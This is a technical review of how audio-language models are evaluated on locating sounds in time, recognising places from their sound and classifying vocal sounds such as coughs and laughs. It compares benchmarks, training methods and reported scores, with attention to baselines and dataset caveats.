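The best models do respectably on ordinary sounds in one-minute recordings, with an mIoU of about 50. LAT-Audio scores 3.2 on single words because it answers in whole seconds. If a word lasts 0.3 seconds, a one-second interval containing the whole word has an IoU of only 0.3.

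Every system did badly on the 17-minute recordings. Length may not be the only reason, since these recordings also come from different sources, and Dai and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a controlled test. On long-recording queries about the content of speech, the middle of MOSS-Audio-8B-Thinking's predicted interval was on average 3,739 seconds from the middle of the true one. No recording in the benchmark lasts longer than 1,200 seconds, so many of the model's answers must have been far beyond the end of the recording, unless the extraction rules misread their units. Shao and colleagues describe predicting times outside the recording as one of two typical failures on long audio. The other is drift, in which the predicted times move further from the true ones as the recording goes on.

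#### Missing times and missing occurrences

Some systems often gave no usable time. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Omni gave none on 69.2 per cent of all queries and on nearly every query about a named sound. FireRedAudio, the overall leader, gave none for 40.9 per cent of the named sounds. Its mIoU on the rest works out at about 52, level with the best models, although it may have answered mainly the easier queries. Besides formatting problems, the missing times include refusals and replies that the sound never occurs, and such replies are wrong in TAG-Bench.

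The models were worst at listing repeated sounds. Most returned one interval or none, whatever the recording contained. Gemini-3.1-Pro returned 3.67 intervals on average, close to the true average of 4.02, but it returned too few on 82.1 per cent of these queries. A few very long lists must have raised the average. Step-Audio-R1 had the best count accuracy, 13.2 per cent, partly because it tends to return several intervals. It also returned too many on a third of the queries with a single true interval.

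#### Thinking variants

Some model families come in a "thinking" variant, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the MOSS-Audio family, the larger thinking variant had an mIoU of 29.6, against 12.8 for the ordinary variant of the same size, and the smaller one had 27.8 against 14.6. Better formatting explains only part of the gap. On described sounds, the larger ordinary variant gave no usable time in 30.8 per cent of its replies. Leaving those replies out would raise its mIoU from 19.1 to about 28, still short of the thinking variant's 50.0.

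The thinking variants' advantage doesn't extend to every model family or every kind of query. Step-Audio-2-mini scored 6.3, while its thinking variant scored 2.7. On single words, the MOSS-Audio thinking variants had a slightly higher mIoU but reached an IoU of 0.5 less often. At the larger size, the model reached it 5.0 per cent of the time with thinking and 15.1 per cent without. Written reasoning may help a model work out which sound the query means, or check several candidates, but it is less clear how it would help the model locate the start and end of a word more precisely. The variants presumably also differ in their training, so the reasoning may not be the cause of these differences.

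#### Models that TAG-Bench leaves out

The 21 systems do not include any of Alibaba's Qwen models, Audio Flamingo Next, or SALMONN-2 and GigaChat Audio, two July 2026 models that their developers equipped for timing. Google also has newer models than Gemini-3.1-Pro, including Gemini-3.8-flash, which Wei and colleagues tested on audio reasoning. The best mIoU a current model could reach on TAG-Bench may therefore be higher than 31.2.

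### What an answer earns without listening

A program that always answers with the whole recording has an IoU equal to the share of the recording that the target fills, which is 7 per cent for the median TAG-Bench query. Always guessing the same shorter interval is only slightly better. If a single target fills 7 per cent of the recording and could be anywhere in it, the best fixed interval has an average IoU of about 7.5 per cent, because a shorter interval fits the target more closely when they overlap but misses it more often.

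TAG-Bench doesn't report the mean share, which determines the program's mIoU. Half the queries have a share of 7 per cent or more, so the mean can't be much below 3.5 per cent and is probably a good deal higher. Seven of the 21 systems scored below 3, so they would have done better by naming the whole recording every time.

A program that always names the whole recording scores much higher on older benchmarks. *SpotSound* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calculates the average share for three of them and introduces a new one, SpotSound-Bench, in which short sounds occur against a busy background. The first row of the table gives that share, which is roughly the program's mIoU. The other rows give the mIoU of models that Sun and colleagues tested.

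| | AudioGrounding | Clotho-Moment | UnAV-100 subset | SpotSound-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share filled by the target | 26 | 33 | 28 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 37.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 47.5 | 22.6 | 25.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 33.5 | 32.5 | 34.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 37.1 | 36.9 | 35.6 | 25.7 |
| TimeAudio | 67.4 | 28.6 | 16.0 | 10.2 |

Audio Flamingo 3 does worse than the whole-recording answer on Clotho-Moment and the UnAV-100 subset, and only 0.4 points better on SpotSound-Bench. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores 32.5 on Clotho-Moment, where the whole-recording answer scores 33 without any listening. Gemini's score alone is therefore no evidence of hearing, but it doesn't show that Gemini ignored the recordings either, since a model that listens and is often wrong can get the same score. SpotSound-Bench separates these two possibilities better, and both Gemini models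 score well above the whole-recording answer there.

A blind model can score even higher by using the text of the query. Wind or a train in an AudioGrounding clip often lasts nearly ten seconds, so answering "0 to 10" for "wind blows" will often give an IoU close to 1. For "a dog barks", a short interval is a better guess. A fair blind baseline would guess from only the query and the length of the recording. Dai and colleagues don't report one for TAG-Bench, nor do Sun and colleagues for their four benchmarks.

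### Why times are hard for a language model

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute models' poor timing to how they represent times, their architecture and their training data. Most training examples pair a whole clip with a caption, so a model can learn that a clip contains barking without learning when the barking occurs.

A model that receives audio as a row of vectors gets their order but no explicit measure of how many seconds have passed. To write "12.3 seconds", it has to work out how far along the row the sound lies and convert that into digits. *On Temporal Binding in Large Audio Language Models* (Primus and Widmer, 2026) reports signs that models handle order and exact times separately. In three open models, the internal vectors for an event's name came to encode roughly where the event occurred in the recording. Shifting these vectors along the direction that encoded position changed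 the models' answers about which event came first, but did not reliably change the start times they wrote. A model may well therefore be able to place a bark after a doorbell without being able to give the time of either.

A popular remedy, also used in Qwen3.5-Omni, is to place written times among the audio vectors. The model in the *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* (2026) receives 12.5 audio vectors a second, with the time in seconds written after every 25 of them ("2", "4", "6" and so on). The model can then find the sound and read off the nearest number. *SALMONN-2* (2026) uses similar markers made from ordinary words and digits, whose meanings the language model has already learned. *Towards Fine-grained Temporal Perception* (2026) also puts time markers among the audio vectors, then applies reinforcement learning. *GigaChat Audio* (Kutsakov, Sadovina and colleagues, 2026) uses regular markers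 for recordings of up to two hours.

### TEMPO

*TEMPO* (Kulkarni, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) starts from Audio Flamingo 3, keeps its audio encoder fixed and makes three changes to how the rest of the model handles time.

First, the model has a dedicated token for every tenth of a second from 0.0 to 60.0, 601 in all. It can therefore write a time as one token, where an ordinary language model uses several, such as "12", "." and "3".

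Second, they added the clock time to the audio. Each audio vector covers 0.04 seconds. Before a vector enters the language model, the projector adds a pattern computed from the vector's time. The pattern is built from waves with periods between 0.08 seconds and a minute. The fast waves distinguish neighbouring moments, and the slow ones distinguish the beginning of the recording from the end.

Third, they changed the penalty for wrong times. Standard training treats every wrong token alike, so answering 4.1 when the truth is 4.0 costs as much as answering 54.0. Kulkarni and colleagues added a second penalty with a softer target. If *t** is the true time, each time *t* in the list gets a target weight proportional to

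exp(−(t − t*)² / 2σ²), with σ = 0.3 seconds.

If the true time is 4.0, the token for 4.1 gets 95 per cent of the weight of the correct token, the token for 4.3 gets 61 per cent, and the token for 5.0 gets less than half a per cent. Training therefore penalises near misses less than distant ones, as IoU does in evaluation.

Training began with about 51,500 artificial examples with evenly spread times and continued with about 32,700 real ones. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight answers to each question, a program scored them against the true times, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. For grounding, the score combined overlap, boundary accuracy and, with a small weight, the number of intervals.

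The grounding test had 5,151 questions. Kulkarni and colleagues counted an interval as correct if its IoU with a true one was at least 0.5. They calculated mIoU by matching individual intervals in both directions, so their mIoU figures are not comparable with TAG-Bench's. The boundary error covers only intervals that roughly matched.

| System | F1 | mIoU | Boundary error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
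| Audio Flamingo 3 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 1.25 |
| Same data, without the three changes | 37.1 | 40.3 | 1.44 |
| TEMPO before reinforcement learning | 46.2 | 48.5 | 1.19 |
| TEMPO | 46.5 | 49.4 | 1.32 |
| TimeAudio | 40.1 | 46.3 | 1.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 48.7 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 47.4 | 49.3 | 1.10 |

Most of the gain came from training on examples that included times, which raised F1 from 3.3 to 37.1. The three changes added nine points. Reinforcement learning, the final step, added almost nothing and made the boundaries slightly worse. Kulkarni and colleagues trained each version only once, so differences as small as 0.3 points may be due to chance.

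A smaller experiment with 2,000 training examples tested the clock-time pattern and the softer penalty separately. The penalty alone raised F1 from 33.9 to 38.0. The clock-time pattern alone raised it only to 34.0, and both together raised it to 38.7. The clock-time pattern seems to help only when training also gives partial credit for close answers.

TEMPO and Qwen3-Omni perform equally well on grounding, although TEMPO is clearly better at several other tasks, such as tracking who speaks when. This is a little disappointing, because the test recordings come from the TACOS collection, and Kulkarni and colleagues had used its training set to teach TEMPO to caption sounds with times. They tested Qwen3-Omni without any training for the task.

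### SpotSound and sounds that are not there

Sun and colleagues' model, SpotSound, uses written markers, one for each second of audio. They built one version on Qwen2-Audio and another on Audio Flamingo 3, again with the audio encoder fixed. The training data combined four existing datasets with 10,000 artificial recordings. For each artificial recording, they trimmed a short clip and inserted it at a random point in 40 to 60 seconds of background sound, so they knew exactly when it occurred without annotating it.

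The Audio Flamingo 3 version raised mIoU on SpotSound-Bench from 7.6 to 57.9. Training on the same data without the markers gave 37.4, so the markers account for about 20 points of the gain. On AudioGrounding, the original model scored 47.5, training alone brought it to 60.3, and the markers brought it to 70.3. On Clotho-Moment, training alone raised the score from 22.6 to 82.8, and the markers added less than three points. SpotSound was trained on other parts of Clotho-Moment, AudioGrounding and UnAV-100, so its results on those datasets partly reflect training on similar material. This effect can be large. TimeAudio, which was also trained on AudioGrounding, scored 67.4 there but only 10.2 on SpotSound-Bench and 12.4 on TAG-Bench.

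SpotSound-Bench is a better test of whether the ability transfers, although its sounds come from the same 100 categories as UnAV-100. Sun and colleagues also checked whether SpotSound had merely learned where targets tend to occur in a recording. They cut out each target sound, put it back at a random position in background sound and tested the model again. The mIoU fell only from 57.9 to 53.2, so learning typical positions can explain little of the score. The cuts may have left audible edges, which could have made the moved sounds easier or harder to find.

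SpotSound's other main feature is that it first determines whether the sound occurs at all, and gives times only if the answer is yes. For each training clip, Sun and colleagues added a query about an absent sound, taken from another clip. A system that marks whatever stands out, like the 2021 baseline, will answer such queries wrongly. They expose this failure more clearly than the phrase swap does, because a swapped phrase may have a correct answer of its own, while no time is correct for an absent sound.

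Sun and colleagues tested several models on pairs of present and absent sounds. The figures are the percentages of correct answers about whether the sound occurs.

| Model | AudioGrounding, present | AudioGrounding, absent | SpotSound-Bench, present | SpotSound-Bench, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 54.5 | 60.7 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 57.6 | 55.1 | 55.5 | 78.0 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 89.1 | 76.0 | 85.5 | 95.0 |
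| SpotSound (Audio Flamingo 3 version) | 93.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 96.5 |

TimeAudio has no row in the table because it could not do the task. When asked whether a sound occurred, it tended to give times even when the sound was absent. A model that learns grounding only from sounds that are present sees no examples where the correct answer is "never". Kimi-Audio did little better than chance.

Without any special training, Audio Flamingo 3 judged correctly whether a sound was in a SpotSound-Bench recording about nine times out of ten, for present and absent sounds alike. But it was poor at locating the sound in time, with an mIoU barely higher than that from marking the whole recording as the answer. SpotSound's large gain on this benchmark therefore came mainly from learning to give the times of sounds. The encoder stayed fixed throughout training, so its vectors must already have held much of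 the timing information.

Some of the "absent" sounds may be present. Sun and colleagues chose sounds that did not appear in the clip's annotations, but Xu, Ma and colleagues point out that people who caption recordings tend to leave out background sounds such as wind. A model that correctly reports faint wind would then be marked wrong. This matters more for AudioGrounding, because its clips are crowded, and might explain part of Audio Flamingo 3's lower score on absent sounds there.

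### Listening again, or asking another program

Even with markers and better training, the model still has to find everything in a single pass. LAT-Audio first generates a timeline of the entire recording, uses it to choose a passage, then cuts that passage out and processes it again. The second pass has less room for drift because it covers a few minutes of audio rather than half an hour.

To train their model, Shao and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro annotate 1,200 hours of long recordings with timestamps. They split the recordings into five-minute pieces because its timestamps were accurate only over short stretches. For speech, a separate alignment program reduced the average error per sentence from 0.67 to 0.10 seconds. For other sounds, the timestamps remained off by 0.81 seconds on average, which limits how precise a model trained on them can become. People then reviewed the questions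 built from these annotations.

Three annotators checked each question in Shao and colleagues' benchmark, and their intervals had an average IoU of 0.90. This is a useful indication of how well people can locate sounds, though probably not very short ones. The events described in the benchmark's captions last about 50 seconds on average, so a one-second disagreement hardly lowers the IoU.

LAT-Audio outperformed earlier models on its designers' benchmark, but on TAG-Bench's 17-minute recordings it scored 8.6 and 5.5, behind Gemini-3.1-Pro and FireRedAudio. Its first pass may pick the wrong passage when the target lasts only a few seconds and is missing from the timeline, in which case listening a second time would not be enough.

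*Augmenting Large Audio-Language Models with Frame-Level Grounding for Fine-Grained Temporal Perception* (2026) uses a separate grounding model to locate sounds. The audio-language model selects the sounds to locate and calls the grounding model, which predicts their intervals. The audio-language model receives the intervals and their durations as text, and can call the grounding model again for other sounds before it answers. This approach is closer to the 2021 baseline than to TEMPO, because a specialised network again does the timing and the language model no longer has to convert a position in a sequence of vectors into digits.

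Specialised systems are still useful. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the 2024 system that Xu, Ma and colleagues had trained on captions without any times scored 38.4 on SpotSound-Bench, well above either Gemini model. The results list the same 38.4 for that system on the UnAV-100 subset, which may be a copying error. But its recall at 0.5 was also higher, at 34.5 per cent against 27.8 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

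## Recognising a place from its sound

Unlike a grounding question, which concerns one sound, a scene question concerns the whole recording. Someone deciding whether a recording comes from a restroom or a bus can listen to the steady background, such as an engine, ventilation or a crowd talking. They can also listen to the reverberation, the way sounds linger as they bounce off nearby surfaces, which is strong in a tiled room and almost absent in a park. Or they can wait for an event that happens in few places, such as a toilet flushing or a coffee grinder starting up.

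A right answer doesn't show which cue the model used. If the options are restroom, bus, park and street, a flush, an echo or the lack of engine and traffic noise would each be enough to pick restroom. The flush requires the least listening. A model that recognises it can infer the place using its text backbone, which has learned that toilets are in restrooms. The model would then have passed by recognising an event, and its answer would be no evidence that it had heard the room's acoustics.

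AIR-Bench's scene questions are hard to answer from the text alone, because the wrong options are chosen at random and both source datasets, CochlScene and TUT 2017, have equal or nearly equal numbers of clips for each place. A score well above 25 per cent therefore means that the recording affected the answers, but it doesn't show which part of the recording did.

### CochlScene and clips that fit two places

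For *CochlScene* (Jeong and Park, 2022), 831 people, mostly in South Korea, used a phone app to record 13 kinds of place: bus, cafe, car, crowded indoor, elevator, kitchen, park, residential area, restaurant, restroom, street, subway and subway station. Most recordings lasted just over a minute, and software cut them into 76,115 ten-second clips. No participant's recordings appear in both the training and test sets, so a system can't score well by recognising a participant's phone or kitchen.

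Jeong and Park left out places with few characteristic sounds, such as bakeries and florists, but kept places that sound alike. Three to five other participants listened to each recording and voted on whether to accept it. They were supposed to reject recordings with no cue to the place, but the cue did not have to be unique, so a cafe recording passed even if it could just as well have come from a restaurant. They voted on the whole recording before the software cut it into ten-second clips, so some clips may contain no cue.

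Overlapping labels limit accuracy in a way that better hearing can't fix. Suppose half the clips from cafes, restaurants and crowded indoor places fit two of those three labels equally well. A perfect listener would have to guess on those clips, and would lose about six percentage points of accuracy over the whole dataset. In AIR-Bench, the loss depends on which distractors are drawn for each question. A question about a cafe has "restaurant" or "crowded indoor" among its three distractors 45 per cent of the time.

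The errors of Jeong and Park's baseline system, a small neural network, are consistent with this. The system was right 66 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 93 per cent for cars to 28 per cent for crowded indoor places. Of the 592 crowded-indoor test clips, it labelled about 166 correctly and 152 as cafes. It labelled only 34 of the 593 cafe clips as crowded indoor places. A busy cafe is a crowded indoor place, so many of those 152 cafe labels may describe the recording accurately and count as errors only because the participant had chosen a different label from the list.

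Jeong and Park suggest that the imbalance comes from telltale sounds. Cafe clips often contain a coffee grinder or an espresso machine, which would keep the network from calling them anything else, while crowded indoor places have no such sound. They likewise attribute the good results for kitchens and restrooms to chopping and flushing. These are guesses that they left to future work to investigate in detail. The network also chose "cafe" more often than "crowded indoor" overall. Its published precision and recall imply about 730 "cafe" answers and about 400 "crowded indoor" answers, although the test set has equal numbers of both. That bias alone would produce some of the imbalance.

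### TUT 2017 and the recordings made a year later

Tampere University of Technology in Finland made TUT 2017 for a yearly challenge called DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events). It covers 15 places, including a forest path, a library, a lakeside beach, a train and a tram. Cafes and restaurants share one label, so the most common kind of confusion in CochlScene can't occur. But the labels still include details that nobody can hear. *TUT Acoustic scenes 2016, Evaluation dataset* (Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen, 2016), which covers the same 15 places, defines the grocery store as medium-sized and the office as one on a typical working day.

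Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen (2018), in *Acoustic Scene Classification*, review the 97 systems entered in the 2017 challenge. These were specialised classifiers, trained on 4,680 labelled ten-second clips and tested on 1,620 new ones. The best system labelled 83.3 per cent of the new clips correctly, and the average was 64.3 per cent.

The organisers had recorded the new clips about a year after the others, in similar or sometimes the same places. They had not meant this to be a separate test, but most systems scored 10 to 20 points lower on the new clips than on the old ones. The systems must have learned something about the original recordings that did not carry over to the new ones.

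A recording of a place also contains information about which city it was made in. In *Improving Acoustic Scene Classification with City Features* (2025), a classifier that named the right kind of place 70.1 per cent of the time could also name the city 34.0 per cent of the time. A system trained on recordings of a few streets may therefore be recognising those streets rather than streets in general. So a high score on a dataset that an audio-language model was trained on is weak evidence that the model can recognise places in general.

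### How well people do

In *Assessment of Human and Machine Performance in Acoustic Scene Classification*, Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen (2017) tested 87 people on the previous year's challenge, which had the same 15 places but 30-second clips. Each person could play labelled examples before hearing 30 test clips, two from each place. They identified the place correctly 54.4 per cent of the time. The systems in that year's challenge averaged about 81 per cent, and the best reached 89.7 per cent.

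The gap between the volunteers and the systems is a limited measure of human hearing, because much of the skill seems to lie in knowing how these 15 labels apply to these recordings. The systems had learned this from hundreds of examples, unlike the volunteers. Listeners who lived in Finland scored 60.4 per cent and the others 53.0. Those who played all the labelled examples scored 56.8, against 44.7 for those who played half of them or fewer. Some people rushed, and those who spent less than 15 seconds per clip on average scored only 33.3. Mesaros and colleagues also tested a research assistant who had helped to record and label the dataset, and he correctly identified 77.1 per cent of the 262 clips that he had not recorded himself.

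An earlier experiment, on a much smaller dataset, had a similar result. In *Acoustic Scene Classification*, Barchiesi, Giannoulis and colleagues (2014) gave volunteers no labelled examples and asked them to rely on their own experience. Choosing from ten places, the volunteers were right 72 per cent of the time, while the systems of the day averaged 55 per cent on the same dataset.

Some clips are hard for both systems and people. The 2016 challenge systems averaged 43 per cent on libraries and the volunteers 32 per cent, since a quiet library sounds much like a quiet home. Systems also labelled some train clips as cafes because they were recorded in the restaurant car, so a system could recognise the sounds correctly and still choose the wrong label.

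Mesaros and colleagues cite a study in which 19 listeners chose among 25 places and were right 70 per cent of the time. Most said they had relied on prominent events. Answer times in the 2016 experiment fit this. Answers given within 15 seconds were right 64.9 per cent of the time, while those that took more than 30 seconds were right only 47.6 per cent of the time, so replaying a clip did not help much if listeners had heard no clear cue. But clips that were hard for any other reason would produce the same pattern.

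The errors of specialised classifiers suggest that they make some use of the background too. In *Hierarchical Interpretable Multitask Audio Representation Learning* (2026), three of them confused residential areas with city centres, and sometimes homes with offices, but never an indoor place with an outdoor one. Reverberation could explain this, although birdsong and passing cars would also help separate indoors from outdoors.

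### Scores of audio-language models

The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) gives TUT 2017 scores for five models. With 15 places, chance is 6.7 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy on TUT 2017 |
|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 43.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 33.8 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 27.9 |
| Step-Audio-chat | 7.4 |

All five scores correspond to whole numbers of clips out of 1,620, so the test was almost certainly the one from the 2017 challenge. Kimi-Audio scored about the same as the average entry in that challenge and 18 points below the winner. It did better than the volunteers, who heard different clips and had three times as long to listen. How impressive this is depends on whether Kimi-Audio had trained on the challenge's labelled clips, as all the 2017 entries had.

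Xiaomi's MiDashengLM (2025) is the clearest case of such training for CochlScene. It scored 74.1 per cent, against 23.9 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 18.3 for Kimi-Audio. Its training data included CochlScene, so it had learned what to call each place. The test question did not list the 13 labels, so a model without that training would have had to come up with "crowded indoor" by itself. Qwen2-Audio, which is older than both of those rivals, scored 51 to 53 per cent on CochlScene when the *Kimi-Audio* researchers tested it. According to *MiDashengLM*, they gave the model the labels to choose from. Much of the 50-point gap between MiDashengLM and its rivals could therefore come from knowing the label names.

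Xiaomi's researchers say they tested on the standard test clips, which should not have been in the training data. However, their data table lists 500 hours for CochlScene, while the published clips total only 211, so the table is wrong or counts something else. CochlScene is also popular for training specialised systems. *Ensemble-Guided Distillation for Compact and Robust Acoustic Scene Classification on Edge Devices* (2025) uses it to prepare small classifiers for a later DCASE dataset with one-second clips.

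Model reports don't routinely include scores on these two datasets. The *MOSS-Audio Technical Report*, for example, covers general question answering, speech captioning and transcription, but no dedicated scene dataset. General benchmarks include some questions about places, but their overall scores don't show how well a model answered those questions.

#### A model that matches sounds with captions

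Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Transductive Zero-Shot Audio Classification with Audio-Language Models*, tested CLAP, a simpler kind of system that writes no text. One encoder turns a recording into a vector, another does the same for a phrase, and training brings each recording's vector closer to that of its caption. To classify a clip, the system compares its vector with those of phrases such as "the sound of a park" and picks the closest. This works well for individual sounds, classifying 89.1 per cent of clips correctly in a collection of 50 sound types.

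Zhou and Wang tested the system on 2,000 clips from ten urban scenes, taken from the dataset that Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen (2018) introduced in *A Multi-Device Dataset for Urban Acoustic Scene Classification*. It identified the scene correctly 11.7 per cent of the time, barely above the 10 per cent expected by chance. Seven other phrasings, some written specifically for places, did no better. A linear probe on the audio vectors reached about 41 per cent.

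Zhou and Wang conclude that the audio encoder barely separates the scenes. That seems a little harsh, because 41 per cent is four times chance. The vectors held some information about the place, but the system could not connect it with place names. Jo and colleagues found a similar gap for city scenes in small audio-language models. This may be because training captions mostly name events. Xu, Ma and colleagues pointed out that people who caption recordings tend to leave out the background. A model may therefore see thousands of captions that mention barking but few that identify a public square. Zhou and Wang tested only one version of CLAP, and others may do better.

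### The wording of the question

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap towards Superhuman Speech Understanding using Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2-Audio about the same recordings in nine ways, and its accuracy ranged from 5.2 to 35.7 per cent depending on the wording. Four students who did the task were right 90.3 per cent of the time. They call the task acoustic scene classification, but its nine labels are mostly noises, such as typing, munching, a vacuum cleaner and a shutting door. Each recording is speech with one of these noises mixed in by software. None of the questions was about where the recording was made.

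Chance is 11.1 per cent with nine labels, so the worst wordings did worse than random guessing. Qwen2-Audio scored between 5.2 and 10.0 per cent on the three wordings that ask for several things (the noises, the environmental sounds or the background elements in the recording), and between 13.7 and 35.7 per cent on the six that ask for one thing, such as the background sound or the atmosphere. The older Qwen-Audio shows the same split, with less than 6 per cent on all three plural wordings and 9 per cent or more on the rest. A fairly simple explanation is that Bu and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it named more than one label, so a model that replied to "what noises" with a list would have failed even if the right noise was on it.

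As printed, the eight alternative wordings also lack the list of labels that ends the standard question. If the list was missing from the test too, the model had to produce the right label without seeing the options, as in the CochlScene comparison. Either way, the recordings were the same for every wording, so the 30-point range reflects how the model replied and not how well its encoder captured the sound.

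With real scenes, asking about the background sound is also different from asking about the place. If a clip contains a hissing espresso machine, the background sound is "a coffee machine" and the place is "a cafe". AIR-Bench uses 50 wordings for each task, which averages out some of the effect of wording, but a scene score from a single wording could easily be 10 points too low.

### Several sounds at once

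Real places usually contain several sounds at once. Harish and Abeßer (2025), in *A Three-Level Evaluation Protocol for Acoustic Scene Understanding*, tested how well two models could separate them. They used 2,000 artificial five-second street recordings, each mixing two to six sounds at known volumes. Some sounds are in the foreground and others are up to 20 decibels quieter. The models had to name the sounds from a list of 26, count them, rank them by loudness and describe the recording in a caption.

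The table gives the naming results in per cent. "Found" is the share of the sounds present that the model named, and "correct" is the share of the sounds it named that were present. The last column is the "correct" score that random picks from the list would get if all 26 sounds were equally common.

| Sounds in the mix | Qwen2.5-Omni, found | Qwen2.5-Omni, correct | Audio Flamingo 2, found | Audio Flamingo 2, correct | Random picks, correct |
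|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29.8 | 44.6 | 44.0 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 23.9 | 50.6 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 50.7 | 41.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 |
| 5 | 16.2 | 53.6 | 42.4 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| 6 | 14.8 | 52.5 | 44.8 | 24.2 | 23.1 |

Qwen2.5-Omni correctly identified fewer than one sound per recording on average, however many were present. A larger share of the sounds it named were correct in busier recordings, but random picks from the list improve faster, because more of the listed sounds are present. This weakens Harish and Abeßer's interpretation that the model invented fewer sounds in those recordings. Audio Flamingo 2 named far more sounds, but when six were present its picks were hardly better than random.

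The models did no better on the other tasks. Qwen2.5-Omni's count was off by 1.5 sounds on average and Audio Flamingo 2's by 2.1, while a program that always answered "four" would be off by about 1.2. When ordering sounds by loudness, they scored 0.51 and 0.47 respectively, where 1 is the correct order, 0 is its exact reverse, and random ordering averages 0.5. Their caption scores changed little with the number of sounds, so a caption can resemble the reference about as closely when the model has missed most of the sounds.

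*SCENEBench* (2026), which lays noise over speech at equal volume, reports related failures: models leave out sounds, give labels that are too general, and follow the language prior in their answers. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can name a place. But a model that picks out only one sound in a busy street recording could still answer many scene questions if that sound reveals the place.

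### Moving the flush to the park

An experimenter could test whether a model uses the event or the background by separating the two. CochlScene makes this fairly easy because each file name identifies the original recording. A restroom clip with a flush usually comes with several others from the same minute in the same room, and some of those will have no flush. The experimenter could then build five versions of each question, always with both "restroom" and "park" among the options.

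| Version | Background | Added or remaining event |
|---|---|---|
| Original | restroom | flush |
| Event removed | restroom | none |
| Event alone | silence | flush |
| Transplant | park | flush |
| Control transplant | park | a cough, equally loud |

A park recording with a flush transplanted into it has no correct scene label, but it can show what the model's answer depends on. Suppose the model answers "restroom" for 70 per cent of the transplants and 5 per cent of the control transplants. The 65-point difference is then due to the flush and not the splice, since the controls are spliced too. If the model answers "park" nearly every time, the background influences its answer more than the flush does.

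The test also needs a version of the recording with the event removed, because a model may have two sufficient cues. It might identify a restroom by the flush when there is one and by the sound of the tiled room when there isn't. A model depends entirely on the flush only if its accuracy drops to chance without it. People should take the same test, since they may not be able to recognise a restroom without a flush either, in which case the model's failure would not be a failure of hearing.

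A toilet flush recorded in a restroom includes the room's echo, so transplanting the flush into another recording moves both. To separate them, the experimenter could start from a close recording with almost no echo and make two versions, one left dry and one with the echo of a tiled room added by software. If the dry flush shifts the model's answer towards "restroom" as much as the echoing one does, the model is responding to the flush and not to the room's echo.

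The test should cover many pairs of places, with each place supplying backgrounds as often as events, so that a bias toward one label cancels out. With 400 transplants, the share of answers that match the event would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Volume also matters, and a sensible range to try would be the levels in Harish and Abeßer's mixes, from quiet background to clear foreground.

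Nobody appears to have published this test for an audio-language model. Sun and colleagues moved target sounds around, but only to test grounding. Harish and Abeßer's recordings are constructed in a similar way, since the volume of every sound is known, but they are mixtures of separate sounds and do not represent a real place.

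## Recognising coughs, laughs and other vocal sounds

When a recording contains speech, a model can answer many questions about the voice from the words alone, for example by calling a speaker sad because the sentence is sad. A cough has no words to transcribe, so the model has to tell it from a sneeze by how it sounds. Vocal sound labels are also less arguable than scene labels. "Cafe" and "crowded indoor place" may both fit the same recording, while categories such as cough and laugh rarely overlap.

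Vocal sound tests are narrow. The usual datasets have five to seven kinds of sound, and each clip contains one of them and little else. The model is given a list of possible answers and only has to pick the best fit, so a crude property of the sound is sometimes enough. A laugh, unlike a sneeze, tends to repeat several times a second, so a model that detects only the repetition can tell them apart.

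### Six sounds on request

Gong, Yu and Glass (2022) built the standard dataset, *VocalSound*, by paying people on Amazon's crowdsourcing site to record themselves laughing, sighing, coughing, clearing their throats, sneezing and sniffing. It has 21,024 clips, 3,504 of each sound, from 3,365 people in 60 countries. The sounds are acted, which Gong and colleagues name as a possible limitation. Few people can sneeze on request, so many of the sneezes must be imitations.

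The dataset includes only clips longer than two seconds, and their average length is 4.2 seconds. A single cough takes about half a second, so a typical cough clip contains several coughs or a lot of silence. Either way, the sound is easier to recognise than a single cough in the middle of a conversation.

Two programs screened the clips. Google's speech recogniser checked for speech, and people reviewed any clip that it transcribed as words, such as "haha". An existing sound classifier then rejected clips that obviously didn't match their label. This second check may have made the dataset slightly easier by removing sounds that are hard for a machine to recognise, but the threshold was low. The first check shows that a model could still sometimes answer from words alone. If a recogniser turns a laugh into "haha", a model that reads only the transcript can choose "laughter". Giving a text-only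 model the recogniser's output for every clip would measure how much this helps. The effect is probably small, since most coughs and sniffs should produce no words.

Gong and colleagues trained a small neural network, with no language model, on 15,570 of the clips and tested it on 3,594 clips from other people. It classified 90.5 per cent of the test clips correctly, compared with 16.7 per cent expected by chance. It did slightly better on clips from women (91.9 per cent) than on clips from men (89.2 per cent).

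### What a score of 94 per cent measures

Several audio-language models score a little higher than that network. The table's scores for Kimi-Audio, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Baichuan-Audio and Step-Audio-chat come from the *Kimi-Audio Technical Report*, and those for Qwen-Audio, Pengi and CLAP come from *Qwen-Audio* (2023).

| System | Accuracy on VocalSound (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 94.9 |
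| Qwen2-Audio | 93.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 93.7 |
| Qwen-Audio | 92.9 |
| Small network trained on VocalSound | 90.5 |
| Pengi | 60.4 |
| Baichuan-Audio | 58.2 |
| CLAP | 49.5 |
| Step-Audio-chat | 28.6 |

The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives almost the same figure for its own model, 93.9. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

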